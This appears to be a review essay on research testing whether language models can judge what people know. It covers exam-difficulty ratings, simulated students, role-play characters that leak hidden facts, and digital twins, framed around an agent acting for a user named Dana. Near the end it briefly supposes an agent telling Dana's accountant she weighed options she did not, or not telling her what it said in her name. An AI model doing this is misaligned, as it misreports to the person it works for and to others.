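In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions, showing them each question with its correct answer. They used 667 questions from the American medical licensing exam, 793 English reading questions from Cambridge exams, and 1,338 verbal and 1,385 maths questions from the SAT, a college admission test. Examiners had already measured how hard each question was for real students, using over 300 students for each medical question.

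Li and colleagues compared the ratings with the students' results using *rank correlation*, which measures how well the ratings put the questions in the right order. It is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It measures resolution, in Tullis and Feder's sense, and ignores whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. Both the order and the overall level matter. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which used Brazil's national school-leaving exam, points out that a model can get the average difficulty roughly right while misordering the questions.

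| Exam | Average of all models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT verbal | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT maths | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

As a rough guide, a judge with a rank correlation of 0.28 would pick the harder of two questions about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 had the best average correlation, 0.44, which corresponds to about 65%. GPT-5 is newer and stronger, but it did worse than GPT-4.1 on every exam except the medical one.

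These results are poor, partly because the task is hard. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports that 17 teams competed in 2024 to predict the difficulty of the same medical questions, and the winning system, trained on examples, reached only 0.25. One explanation is that the question writers follow strict rules against padding, red herrings and complicated wording, so the text gives few clues to how hard a question is. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that human experts' ratings match students' results poorly. Since no people rated these questions, the low correlations don't show that models are worse than teachers at this.

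Rank correlation can't show whether models overattribute knowledge to people. To examine this, Li and colleagues looked at the spread of the ratings and found that the ratings clustered towards the easy end of the scale. They conclude that advanced models overestimate what students can do.

This is probably right, but the evidence is less direct than it looks. For the medical questions, the instructions asked for a rating between 0 and 1, but the true values ran up to 1.3, so some of the shift towards "easy" may come from the scale. The instructions also didn't define "easy" or "hard", so a model might call an SAT question easy while correctly expecting 60% of students to get it right. Tullis and Feder avoided this problem by asking people for percentages.

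The models also agreed with each other more than with the students. When different judges share an error, averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. Combining the best 14 models' ratings of the SAT maths questions raised the correlation from 0.56 for the best single model to 0.66, but adding weaker models lowered it. In medicine, combining models didn't help.

### What models themselves find hard

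Li and colleagues also had the models sit the exams, this time without seeing the answers, and treated them as a class of 21 students. To work out how hard each question was for this class, they used the *Rasch model*, a standard formula in educational testing. It places each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

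A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of who got which questions right.

The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was 0.13 in medicine, 0.39 in SAT maths, and about 0.3 for the other two exams. Li and colleagues describe these correlations as even worse than those for the models' ratings. They are worse than those for GPT-4.1's ratings, but their average over the four exams is 0.28, the same as for the ratings of all the models.

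The reason for the low figure in medicine is that the models could answer nearly everything:

| Exam | Share of all questions that over 90% of models solved | Share of the third hardest for students that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT verbal | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 54.6% | 32.2% |

The results in the medical row resemble those of the invented model that knew 99% of common facts and 95% of rare ones, because whether students found a question hard made little difference to whether the models could answer it. In the other three exams, the models did noticeably worse on the questions that students found hard, so a model's own success on those exams is weak but real evidence about what other people know.

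One possible remedy is a *simulated novice*, a language model instructed to answer or behave as a person with limited knowledge. Li and colleagues told each model that it was a weak, average or strong student, and had it both answer the questions and rate them. The instructions typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 93.9% of the questions right when told it was a weak medical student, and 94.6% when given no role.

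No single role reliably improved the ratings, but when Li and colleagues averaged each model's ratings across the roles, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47, and the average for all models rose from 0.28 to 0.35. They think averaging cancelled out noise, and don't take the gain as a sign that the models understood weak students. On the SAT, averaging also turns three labels into a finer scale, which can raise the correlation by itself. But GPT-5 gained about as much on the Cambridge questions, which it had rated from 1 to 100. Averaging several ratings made by the same model without a role would show whether the roles contributed anything.

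Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had much more success with simulated novices. They had models play classes of American pupils of varying ability in grades 4, 8 and 12, and used the answers to estimate how hard each maths question was. The best correlations between these estimates and real pupils' results were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades respectively. Giving the simulated pupils names instead of ID numbers helped, as did varying the names by gender and race.

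The two results can be reconciled. Acquaye and colleagues found that Gemma, which is relatively weak at maths, predicted real difficulty better than the stronger Llama and Qwen models. A simulated class is useful only if its pupils make mistakes, and GPT-5 makes almost none. This is good evidence that greater ability can make a model worse at simulating students, but not that it makes a model worse at judging them, because no model in the simulated classroom judges students.

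### Whether this is the curse of knowledge

Li and colleagues use the phrase "curse of knowledge" for two findings: models find many hard questions trivial, and they keep answering correctly when told to act as weak students. Neither fits Camerer and colleagues' definition of the curse. An accountant who finds depreciation easy has the curse only if this makes her think that Dana finds it easy too. Similarly, a model that plays a weak student badly may or may not also misjudge weak students.

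A proper test would need uninformed judges, but Li and colleagues showed every model every answer. Comparing strong models with weak ones is a poor substitute. If knowledge damaged judgement, the models that did best on the exams should have given the worst ratings. But the two versions of Llama 2, which answered fewer than half the questions correctly, gave almost useless ratings, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.10. The strong models show no clear pattern. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4.1 and rated them less well, but DeepSeek-R1 answered more correctly than GPT-4o and rated them equally well.

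Another measurement by Li and colleagues is a better test of whether models start from their own knowledge. A model that did so should rate the questions it gets wrong as harder than the ones it gets right. Li and colleagues calculated how often a model rated a question it had answered wrongly as harder than one it had answered correctly. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 if the ratings are unrelated to the model's own mistakes and 1 if the model rates every question it got wrong as harder than every question it got right. The average was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.67.

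The low figure suggests that the models were not simply projecting their own success and failure onto students. It does not quite support Li and colleagues' conclusion that models lack insight into their own limits, because the models were rating difficulty for students. Even a model that knew exactly which questions it would fail would be right to disregard that knowledge if students fail different ones.

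This test works best on models of intermediate strength, because strong models may make too few mistakes and weak models give ratings that are close to random. GPT-5 got only about 36 of the medical questions wrong, and some of those may have been slips. On the Cambridge questions, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-32B and Phi-4 each made between 160 and 175 mistakes, and their ratings had correlations of 0.40 to 0.44 with the students' results. Their AUROCs were still only 0.54 to 0.57, which makes it hard to believe that their ratings started from whether they could answer the question themselves.

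A stronger objection is that the models saw the correct answers when they made their ratings, including answers to questions they would otherwise have failed. If seeing the answer makes a question look easy, it would do so for every question, and the difficulty ratings would all be too low without tracking the model's own mistakes. Li and colleagues found this pattern. Tullis and Feder's students also gave higher estimates when the answer was on the screen. The results therefore count against projection from what a model learned in training, but leave open whether it projects from what is in its input. Having the same model rate the same questions with and without the answers would settle this.

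### Newer models

Later experiments suggest that models have improved little at this task. Xiong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the same medical questions, and its difficulty ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real difficulty. On 158 questions from the exam for physician assistants, the correlation was 0.49. GPT-5 had scored 0.36 on the full medical collection, but the difference between the models could be chance because Claude Opus 5 rated only 201 of those questions.

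The way a model is asked to judge difficulty may matter more than which model is used. Xiong and colleagues found that models with publicly available weights did better when they picked the harder of two questions than when they rated each question separately. A program combined the choices into a single scale. They cite an earlier test on reading questions in which the same change raised GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.18 to 0.40. With a few more signals, such as how confident other models were in their answers, the publicly available models matched Claude Opus 5 on both exams. The signals from models taking the exam added so little to the comparisons that the gain could have been chance, which again suggests that a model's own performance is a poor guide to people's.

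*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of Li's team, tested newer OpenAI models on 1,443 college admission questions, apparently the SAT verbal collection with some additions. Examiners had classed about 36% of the questions as easy, 34% as medium and 30% as hard. At the default settings, GPT-4.1 chose the right label 53.5% of the time and outperformed GPT-5.4. The reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) recognized easy questions fairly well but did extremely badly on hard ones, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. The best result from any of the OpenAI models came from GPT-4.1 without labelled examples, although examples would have shown it what the examiners meant by "hard". A much smaller language model that the researchers trained for the task did better.

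This is the clearest sign that models overestimate students, and that they may do so more as they become more capable. But it comes from one exam and one company's models, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether knowing the answers caused the overestimates. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on the stronger models released since.

### False consensus in earlier models

Projection can involve views as well as knowledge. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) looked for the false consensus effect in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They used four stories that Ross, Greene and House had given to students in 1977. In one, a professor lets the class vote on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three. The models played 40 invented students and estimated what percentage of people would agree with their choice.

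In the original study, people who chose an option estimated its popularity about 17 to 22 points higher than people who rejected it. The models' gaps ranged from 0 to 40 points, averaged about 11, and were statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story.

It is doubtful that the models were projecting, though. When they chose for themselves, they nearly always picked the same option in a given story, so Choi and colleagues told them which option they had chosen. An assigned choice is not evidence of what other people want. But a model playing a student who has made that choice might give a high estimate because real students do. It would then be imitating a human bias rather than showing one of its own.

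If the models had been anchoring on the choice and adjusting too little, more reasoning should have reduced the gap, but it did so only sometimes. In a story about a vote on funding for space research, GPT-4's gap fell from 20 points to 7.5 when it was told to reason and then reconsider. In a story about signing a release for a supermarket's television commercial, the same instructions raised the gap from 8 points to nearly 25. These models are now more than two years old, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

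### Estimating one person's knowledge

Dana's agent has to judge one person rather than a whole class of students, and it could look for clues in her emails. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tested a similar approach using a company's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Seven models read messages that 27 people had written or could have seen over several years. For each person, the models listed technical terms and estimated whether the person knew them. The people then rated their own knowledge of the same terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

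The models' average errors ranged from 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 for GPT-4o and GPT-5. If the self-ratings had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who always answered 50 would have been off by 25 points on average, a smaller error than five of the seven models had. The estimates tended to be poor for people who had written very few messages, but beyond that they did not steadily improve with more messages, even though one person had written over 10,000. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many workplace messages are brief acknowledgements, small talk or coordination, which reveal little about what anyone knows. Three years of Dana's emails to the mill might be just as uninformative about spreadsheets.

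These errors don't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated what people knew, because Watanabe and Ishimaru measured absolute errors. If Dana rates her knowledge of spreadsheets at 30, estimates of 60 and 0 are both off by 30 points. But an agent relying on the first would give her formulas she can't repair, while one relying on the second would explain what a column is, which she already knows. They also instructed the models to rate a term as unknown when there was too little evidence that the person knew it. A model that followed this instruction would often rate people too low because they had never mentioned something.

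Self-ratings are also a questionable standard for what people know. In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) collected 515 conversations in which people used a shopping assistant to find a bicycle, camera, laptop, pair of running shoes or smartwatch that matched a short story. Before starting, each person rated their own expertise and then took a 30-item test on the product. The ratings and test scores agreed only weakly, and many people who called themselves intermediate or expert did badly on the test.

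Kostric and colleagues argue that the test is the better measure because it predicted success at the task. People with high test scores found the right product 40.4% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with low scores. Self-described experts did worse than self-described novices (36.4% against 44.4%). Each test-score group had only about 100 people, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Even so, the weak agreement between the ratings and the test is enough reason to distrust the ratings.

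Kostric and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 read the conversations and classify each person as a novice, intermediate or expert. The models were right between 21% and 49% of the time, depending on the instructions. Two smaller models that the researchers trained on some of the conversations reached about 52%. But the researchers had defined novices as the bottom fifth of test scores and experts as the top fifth, which left about 60% of people as intermediate. A program that always answered "intermediate" would therefore have been right more often than any of the models.

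The models may have failed mainly because the conversations contained little evidence of the speaker's expertise. Experts mentioned more technical features than novices (9.0 per conversation against 6.8), but they also talked more, so features made up a similar share of what each group said about their needs (63% for experts and 60% for novices). Tullis and Feder think people have the same difficulty, and the lack of evidence would affect a model regardless of what it knew about cameras.

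In one version of the test, the model updated its estimate of the user's knowledge after each message but was told never to lower it. Kostric and colleagues chose this rule for stability, but an agent that followed it could not correct an overestimate. If Dana pasted a sentence about depreciation from her accountant's email and the agent raised its estimate of her accounting knowledge, nothing she wrote afterwards could bring the estimate down.

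### Asking the person

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, began with an even harder version of the problem, in which the model has seen only one question from the user. They gave GPT-4o 100 questions from two collections, one on academic subjects and the other on school science, and asked it to rate each asker on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". They repeated this five times per question and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

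With a simple instruction, agreement was 0.41 for the academic questions and 0.31 for the science questions. Some other methods were more consistent, but often only because they nearly always answered "unknown" or took a majority vote over several attempts.

The right answer was "unknown", because the questions came from test collections rather than users, and anyone can copy a sentence full of jargon. GPT-4o gave that answer for 83% of the science questions but only 28% of the academic ones. For the other academic questions, it assigned a level of knowledge to a person it knew nothing about.

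In PASSING, Cao and Huang's solution, the agent asks questions before it explains. In one of their examples, a user wants to know why telescopes with large apertures can show fainter objects. The agent asks whether the user knows how light-gathering power differs from magnification. The user says they had always thought a bigger aperture was mainly for zooming in. The agent then asks how they would collect more rainwater, and the user works out that a wider opening might catch more light too. The agent classes the user as an advanced beginner and explains the rest in simple terms. These questions make people show what they understand, whereas asking Dana "Are you comfortable with formulas?" would only get a self-rating.

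PASSING asked an average of 1.2 questions and then placed between 77% and 87% of simulated users at the right level, depending on the model and the question collection. Methods that didn't ask were right 16% to 22% of the time. The comparison favors PASSING because the same question could come from a user at any of the five levels, so a method that saw only the question could not be expected to do better than 20%. The result shows that users' answers contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence that PASSING asks better questions than a simpler method would.

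It was also unusually easy to judge what the users knew. Each was a copy of GPT-4o mini with an assigned level and a list of concepts that someone at that level would know, taken from a map of the knowledge needed to understand the answer. The agent had the same map with only the levels removed, so it knew which concepts to ask about, whereas nobody has drawn such a map for Dana. When ten graduate students in computer science and AI replaced the simulated users, accuracy fell to between 56% and 77%, even though the students were also acting out levels that the researchers had assigned and described to them.

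A real agent would have to find the questions that reveal what a person knows itself, and this may be difficult. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that models are poor at judging which reading questions separate stronger students from weaker ones.

Better estimates of the user's level made the answers only slightly clearer to the simulated users, who rated them about 4% more comprehensible on average. The graduate students' ratings rose more, from around 3.4 to 4.6 out of 5, but they may have been rating the experience of being asked as well as the answer.

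Unlike Watanabe and Ishimaru, Cao and Huang report the direction of the errors. Across both models and both question collections, PASSING misrated 64 of 330 simulated users, 52 of them too low. It overrated only two of the 66 novices but underrated 31 of the 66 experts. With GPT-4o and the academic questions, it rated only one of the 14 experts correctly.

This is the opposite of what the curse of knowledge predicts. An agent with the same tendency would be more likely to explain yeast to Dana than to leave her with a formula she can't read. But the result may be due to the simulated experts, since GPT-4o mini may not sound like an expert even when given the whole list of concepts. PASSING also asks people to demonstrate what they know, and someone who gives a short answer to a question they find trivial can look as if they know very little.

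## Experiments in which models speak or act as someone who knows less

When Dana's agent writes to her accountant in her name, it has to estimate correctly what she knows and then stay within that estimate when writing. Otherwise, the email may include things she doesn't know. Researchers have mostly studied this with fictional characters, because an experimenter can decide exactly what a character knows and can therefore tell when a model goes beyond it.

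### Scenes that differ only in the hidden fact

In Zhang's role-playing games, the model's input describes its character and records the scene, and a companion then asks the character about what happened. In the scene with the two mechanics, the record contains the Spanish sentence about the mirror and a list of the character's languages, which doesn't include Spanish.

A character who says that the mirror is in the warehouse has almost certainly got this from the sentence. But "check the basement" might just be a guess, since people in stories often hide things in basements. To separate the two, Zhang wrote every scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden object and its place, and then compared how often replies named each version's fact:

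net use = share of replies naming their own version's fact − share naming the other version's fact

Suppose version A hides a mirror in the warehouse and version B hides a glove in the basement. A model that ignores both sentences but says "basement" in 30% of its replies will seem to use the hidden fact in version B. It will say "basement" just as often in version A, so subtracting one rate from the other gives a net use of zero. A model that always repeats the hidden fact scores 100 points. The method measures a rate over many replies and can't show which replies were guesses.

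The first study used 288 scenes and 11 small and medium-sized models whose weights anyone can download. Net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know, and 72 points for English speech that the record marked as inaudible. Every model scored above 45 on both. One character described speech it could not hear as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden fact.

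Net use of foreign speech also depended on what the companion asked. It was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, and about 50 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it or what to do next. The lower figures are arguably more worrying in an agent, because the companion had not asked for the hidden fact.

In a separate conversation, Zhang asked each model whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of the scenes with foreign speech. Net use was 68 points across the scenes that models read correctly, so misreading the record does not explain the result. Some of the other errors can be explained by misreading, since GLM-4.7-Flash always answered that the character understood, and two other models often misread the label on inaudible speech.

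A list of languages is an indirect way to tell a model that a character understood nothing. Marking the speech as not understood lowered net use by 22 points, and stating plainly that the character did not speak the language lowered it by 33. Even with that statement, net use stayed between 39 and 69 points for six of the 11 models.

The second study added actions the character could not see and private messages it could not read. In 96 new scenes with invented characters, net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for foreign speech, 61 for unseen actions and 72 for private messages. The private messages are closest to Dana's situation, since her agent reads emails she has not opened.

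Hidden facts also affected what characters did. Four of the models chose which of two places the character would search. They chose a place 49 to 63 percentage points more often when the hidden fact pointed to it than when the fact pointed to the other place. Students in the violin experiments made a similar but much smaller mistake.

### Models that kept to what their character knew

Most of the proprietary models did far better. The table shows the results when the companion asked what the speakers had said, the question the open-weight models got wrong most often. The last column shows how often characters who knew the foreign language reported what was said in it.

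| Model | Net use of foreign speech | Net use of unheard speech | Use of speech the character understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 93.8% |

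The last column matters because a model could avoid every leak by having its character say nothing. These models withheld what the character could not know and still reported what the character could know, so the task is possible.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception among the proprietary models, but its net use of foreign speech fell from 26 points to 3 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high. Reasoning helped the open-weight models much less. Their average for foreign speech barely changed, and their average for unheard speech fell by 9 points, almost entirely because of Qwen3.8-27B. With reasoning, GLM-4.7-Flash's net use of foreign speech rose from 63 points to 89. In one case its reasoning included the fact that the character did not understand the language, but its reply then gave the wallet's location.

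Larger models did not reliably leak less either. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use of foreign speech rose from 14 points for the smallest model to 83 for one about eleven times larger. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 13 points to 70, then fell to 46 for the largest model. The smallest models may leak less because they use less of everything in the scene. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, far larger than any of these, leaked about as much as the typical small model.

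Some models also kept to their character's knowledge in one format but not in another. Gemma-4-31B leaked speech its character had not heard in the first study but almost never did so in the early part of the second, so Zhang swapped features of the two formats one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a new set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B the important feature was the description of the character, and changing it raised net use from 9 points to 68. When Zhang changed the layout, description, instructions and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point.

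At least for some models, a good result in one format is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well in another. Dana's inbox is unlike either of Zhang's formats, so her agent's developer would have to test the agent on something like her inbox.

### Changing the instructions or the input

In a third study, Zhang asked the open-weight models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. This helped little, lowering net use by 6 points, from 82 to 76 for foreign speech and from 87 to 81 for unheard speech. Adding a rule that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but it also lowered the use of permitted speech by 9 points.

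Asking a model to list what the character could perceive and then answer from that list worked better. It cut net use by 65% on average in the first study. But it helped only when the list was right, and six models often listed speech that the character had not heard.

Zhang also had models filter the scene themselves before replying. This removed much of the hidden content, but it also removed permitted content. The models' use of speech in languages the character knew fell by 29 points, and their use of messages the character had read fell by 41. Qwen3.8-27B replaced a Japanese sentence with a note that somebody had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese. An agent that filtered this way might treat Dana as unaware of mail she had already read.

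The reliable solution was to filter events outside the model. A program used the game's records to replace each event hidden from a character with the part the character could still observe, such as someone appearing to put something away. Across the open-weight models, average net use of the hidden facts fell from 61 points to zero, with no loss of permitted content, and those facts no longer affected where characters searched. Deleting the events entirely also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the observable part only 32% of the time, compared with 100% when the program kept it.

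In Dana's case, the part of the system that drafts her emails would receive a line such as "the mill has sent an attachment, which Dana has not opened". Another part would still have to read the attachment and tell her about the soya. The method also depends on accurate records, and a log showing that she opened an email doesn't show that she read all of it.

### Stating what someone knows and using it

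Zhang's models could usually say what a character had perceived, but often failed to use this when speaking as the character. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap when models only had to predict or judge someone else's behaviour. They used language models to help write two-sentence stories, and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators had approved. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models answered three two-choice questions about each story. For this one, the questions were whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether it would be reasonable for her to pay.

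| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 15% means GPT-4o nearly always judged Mary as if she knew about the mould. The judgement question is a little unfair, because "reasonable" can also mean that something turned out well, and buying mouldy chips doesn't. The behaviour question doesn't have this problem, and GPT-5 still got it wrong about a third of the time. GPT-5 is the newest model tested, and much stronger models have come out since.

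Thinking step by step helped only somewhat. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o had to predict what her neighbour would do. It reasoned that the snake was dangerous, so the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. But the neighbour could see only the toolbox and would more likely offer to carry it.

Reminding the models of their own answers worked better. When Gu and colleagues included a model's answer about Mary's awareness in the next question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 83% on behaviour but only 42% on judgement. These models had the right information about Mary but often did not use it without a reminder. People in Keysar's hidden-object games made a comparable mistake when they reached for objects they knew the director could not see.

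An agent may have to keep track for months of what Dana knows, which takes more memory than following a two-sentence story. FANToM, a test from 2023, uses conversations in which people leave and come back, so each of them misses something. The best model that year correctly answered every question about what the participants knew in only 12% of the conversations. GPT-5.5 reached 67% in a smaller rerun in 2026, still below the 87.5% that graduate students scored in the original study.

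*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) simulates speakers who change their minds at a planned point in a conversation, and its test includes questions about what a speaker believed before the change. Dana's agent also needs to remember what she knew earlier. If she first hears about supplier B in June, the agent should not treat her May order as a decision against it.

### Pretending not to know what training taught

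Filtering a model's input doesn't remove what it learned in training. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could set such knowledge aside while playing one of 40 real and fictional characters. For example, a model playing Shakespeare had to say whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess player in the series *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate conversation, it had to say who taught her chess, choosing from four names or descriptions and "I cannot answer that question", which counted as correct.

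All six models more often recognised a limit on the character's knowledge and answered anyway than failed to recognise the limit. GPT-4o correctly said that a person or thing was unknown to the character 91% of the time, but declined to answer only 19% of the questions that followed from this. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit but answered anyway in 88% of cases involving people from outside the character's world, compared with only 4.5% of cases involving modern things such as smartphones.

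Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress. The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked for both "the correct answer" and the answer the character would give. The question about Beth Harmon has a correct answer that a model could give instead of declining, whereas the smartphone question, which asked what Shakespeare usually did when his battery died, has none.

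A model can also fail to decline without leaking knowledge. GPT-4o answered roughly 570 questions about people despite recognising the limit, and it chose the true answer for only 60 of them. That is about 11%, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four concrete answers. GPT-4o may have been playing an ignorant character by choosing wrong answers. GPT-5.5 chose the true answer for 519 of 643 such questions (81%), which looks much more like the curse of knowledge.

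GPT-4o declined 10% of questions about people, but 81% when it first answered the question about recognition in the same conversation. Han and colleagues warn that the model may only have been staying consistent with the "No" it had just given. They did not test whether the effect lasts through a long task, which may matter more to a developer than the reason for the effect.

Forecasting is a harder test because the model has no single fact to avoid mentioning. To measure how well models predict events without waiting years for results, some researchers ask about past events and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The answers to 201 questions became known before any model's training data ended, and the rest only after every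 model's training data had ended. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before January 2023.

They measured errors with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose answers they might have seen than on the others. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, one model forecast 100% and pointed out that Turkey and Hungary had already ratified the treaty.

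Most leaks were harder to see. When reasoning models had to explain their forecasts, 98.8% of their explanations contained no forbidden information, but their remaining gap was larger than the other models' (0.097 against 0.067). A developer therefore can't confirm from an agent's reasoning that the agent has ignored something.

The 52% figure is rough. Counting from January 2023, the questions with known answers were at most about 15 months away and the others were at least two years away, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly should have done worse on the second group. Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups (0.232 and 0.243), but they made their forecasts shortly after each question opened, so their scores don't show whether the second group was harder to forecast from January 2023.

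A comparison on the same questions is more convincing. For events in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data officially ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's training data can cover events up to a few months after its official end date. If GPT-5.1's data covered some of these events, the true effect of knowing the answers would be larger than the comparison suggests.

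Telling a model to ignore later events works better when the question is directly about those events. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that three models changed their answers as intended for 82.5% of direct factual questions, but for only 19.2% of questions where the forbidden event mattered indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if it knew nothing after 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, which requires it to disregard the pandemic even though the question doesn't mention it. Dana's agent faces the indirect problem whenever it decides how much to explain, because its task doesn't include the question of whether she knows what depreciation is.

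On these indirect questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and its non-reasoning counterpart about 14%. Reasoning models did worse in the forecasting experiments, but the two results need not conflict. A model that reasons about the Olympics can identify the pandemic and work out the answer someone would have given without it, but it has no comparable way to work out what probability it would have given to a ceasefire without information about the result.

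Reasoning can also lower accuracy. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested GPT-4o on a selection of the indirect questions. It answered correctly 51% of the time with the basic instruction, 25% when it also had to think step by step, and 65% when it first had to state its cutoff in one short sentence. Gu's reminders, Zhang's lists and Han's opening question helped in a similar way. Having a model state the limits of what the other person knows just before it answers seems more useful than having it think for longer, although none of these methods worked for every model.

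### From invented characters to real people

A game's records show what a character heard, so Zhang's models only had to stay within a limit they were given, but Dana's agent has to work out for itself what she knows. A model that never leaked knowledge in Zhang's scenes could still assume that Dana understands depreciation, because those scenes don't test whether a model can estimate what someone knows.

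A model that fails at role-play won't necessarily fail as an agent either. Models may give characters too much knowledge partly because characters in stories often know more than they should. And a game character isn't supposed to benefit from what the model knows, whereas Dana uses an agent because it knows things she doesn't. The agent should use its knowledge of tax when it advises her about the oven. It errs when it tells the accountant that Dana has weighed up both options, or when it doesn't tell Dana what it has said in her name. A role-play test wouldn't distinguish good advice from false claims about Dana, since both use knowledge she lacks.

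A developer could still use Zhang's method with an agent by preparing two copies of Dana's inbox that differ only in an email she hasn't opened, then checking whether the messages the agent writes in her name differ in the same way. This would detect knowledge that leaks into the messages from the inbox, but not knowledge from the model's training.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models play participants in classic experiments, with each participant identified only by a title and surname. In one experiment, the participants had to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With the more recent models of the time, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, 660°C. The researchers called this *hyper-accuracy distortion*. When they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old girl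 who wonders how long a drive to the moon would take, the girl divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and got 3,982 hours. GPT-5 also showed too much knowledge when it played a weak medical student.

A *digital twin* is a model that simulates one particular real person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made twins of 1,784 Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, including tests of reasoning. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies. Across 164 measures, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.20. Twins given only demographic facts such as age, education and income reached 0.15, so the hundreds of personal answers added little. Several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

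On questions with objectively right answers, the twins "tended to display perfect knowledge", which Peng and colleagues compare to the curse of knowledge. The twins also made more rational choices than the people they copied. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that twins did not show several common human biases, and that anchors had little effect on them when they could retrieve the relevant fact. So a model can greatly overstate what a person knows without sharing the human tendency to stay too close to a starting number.

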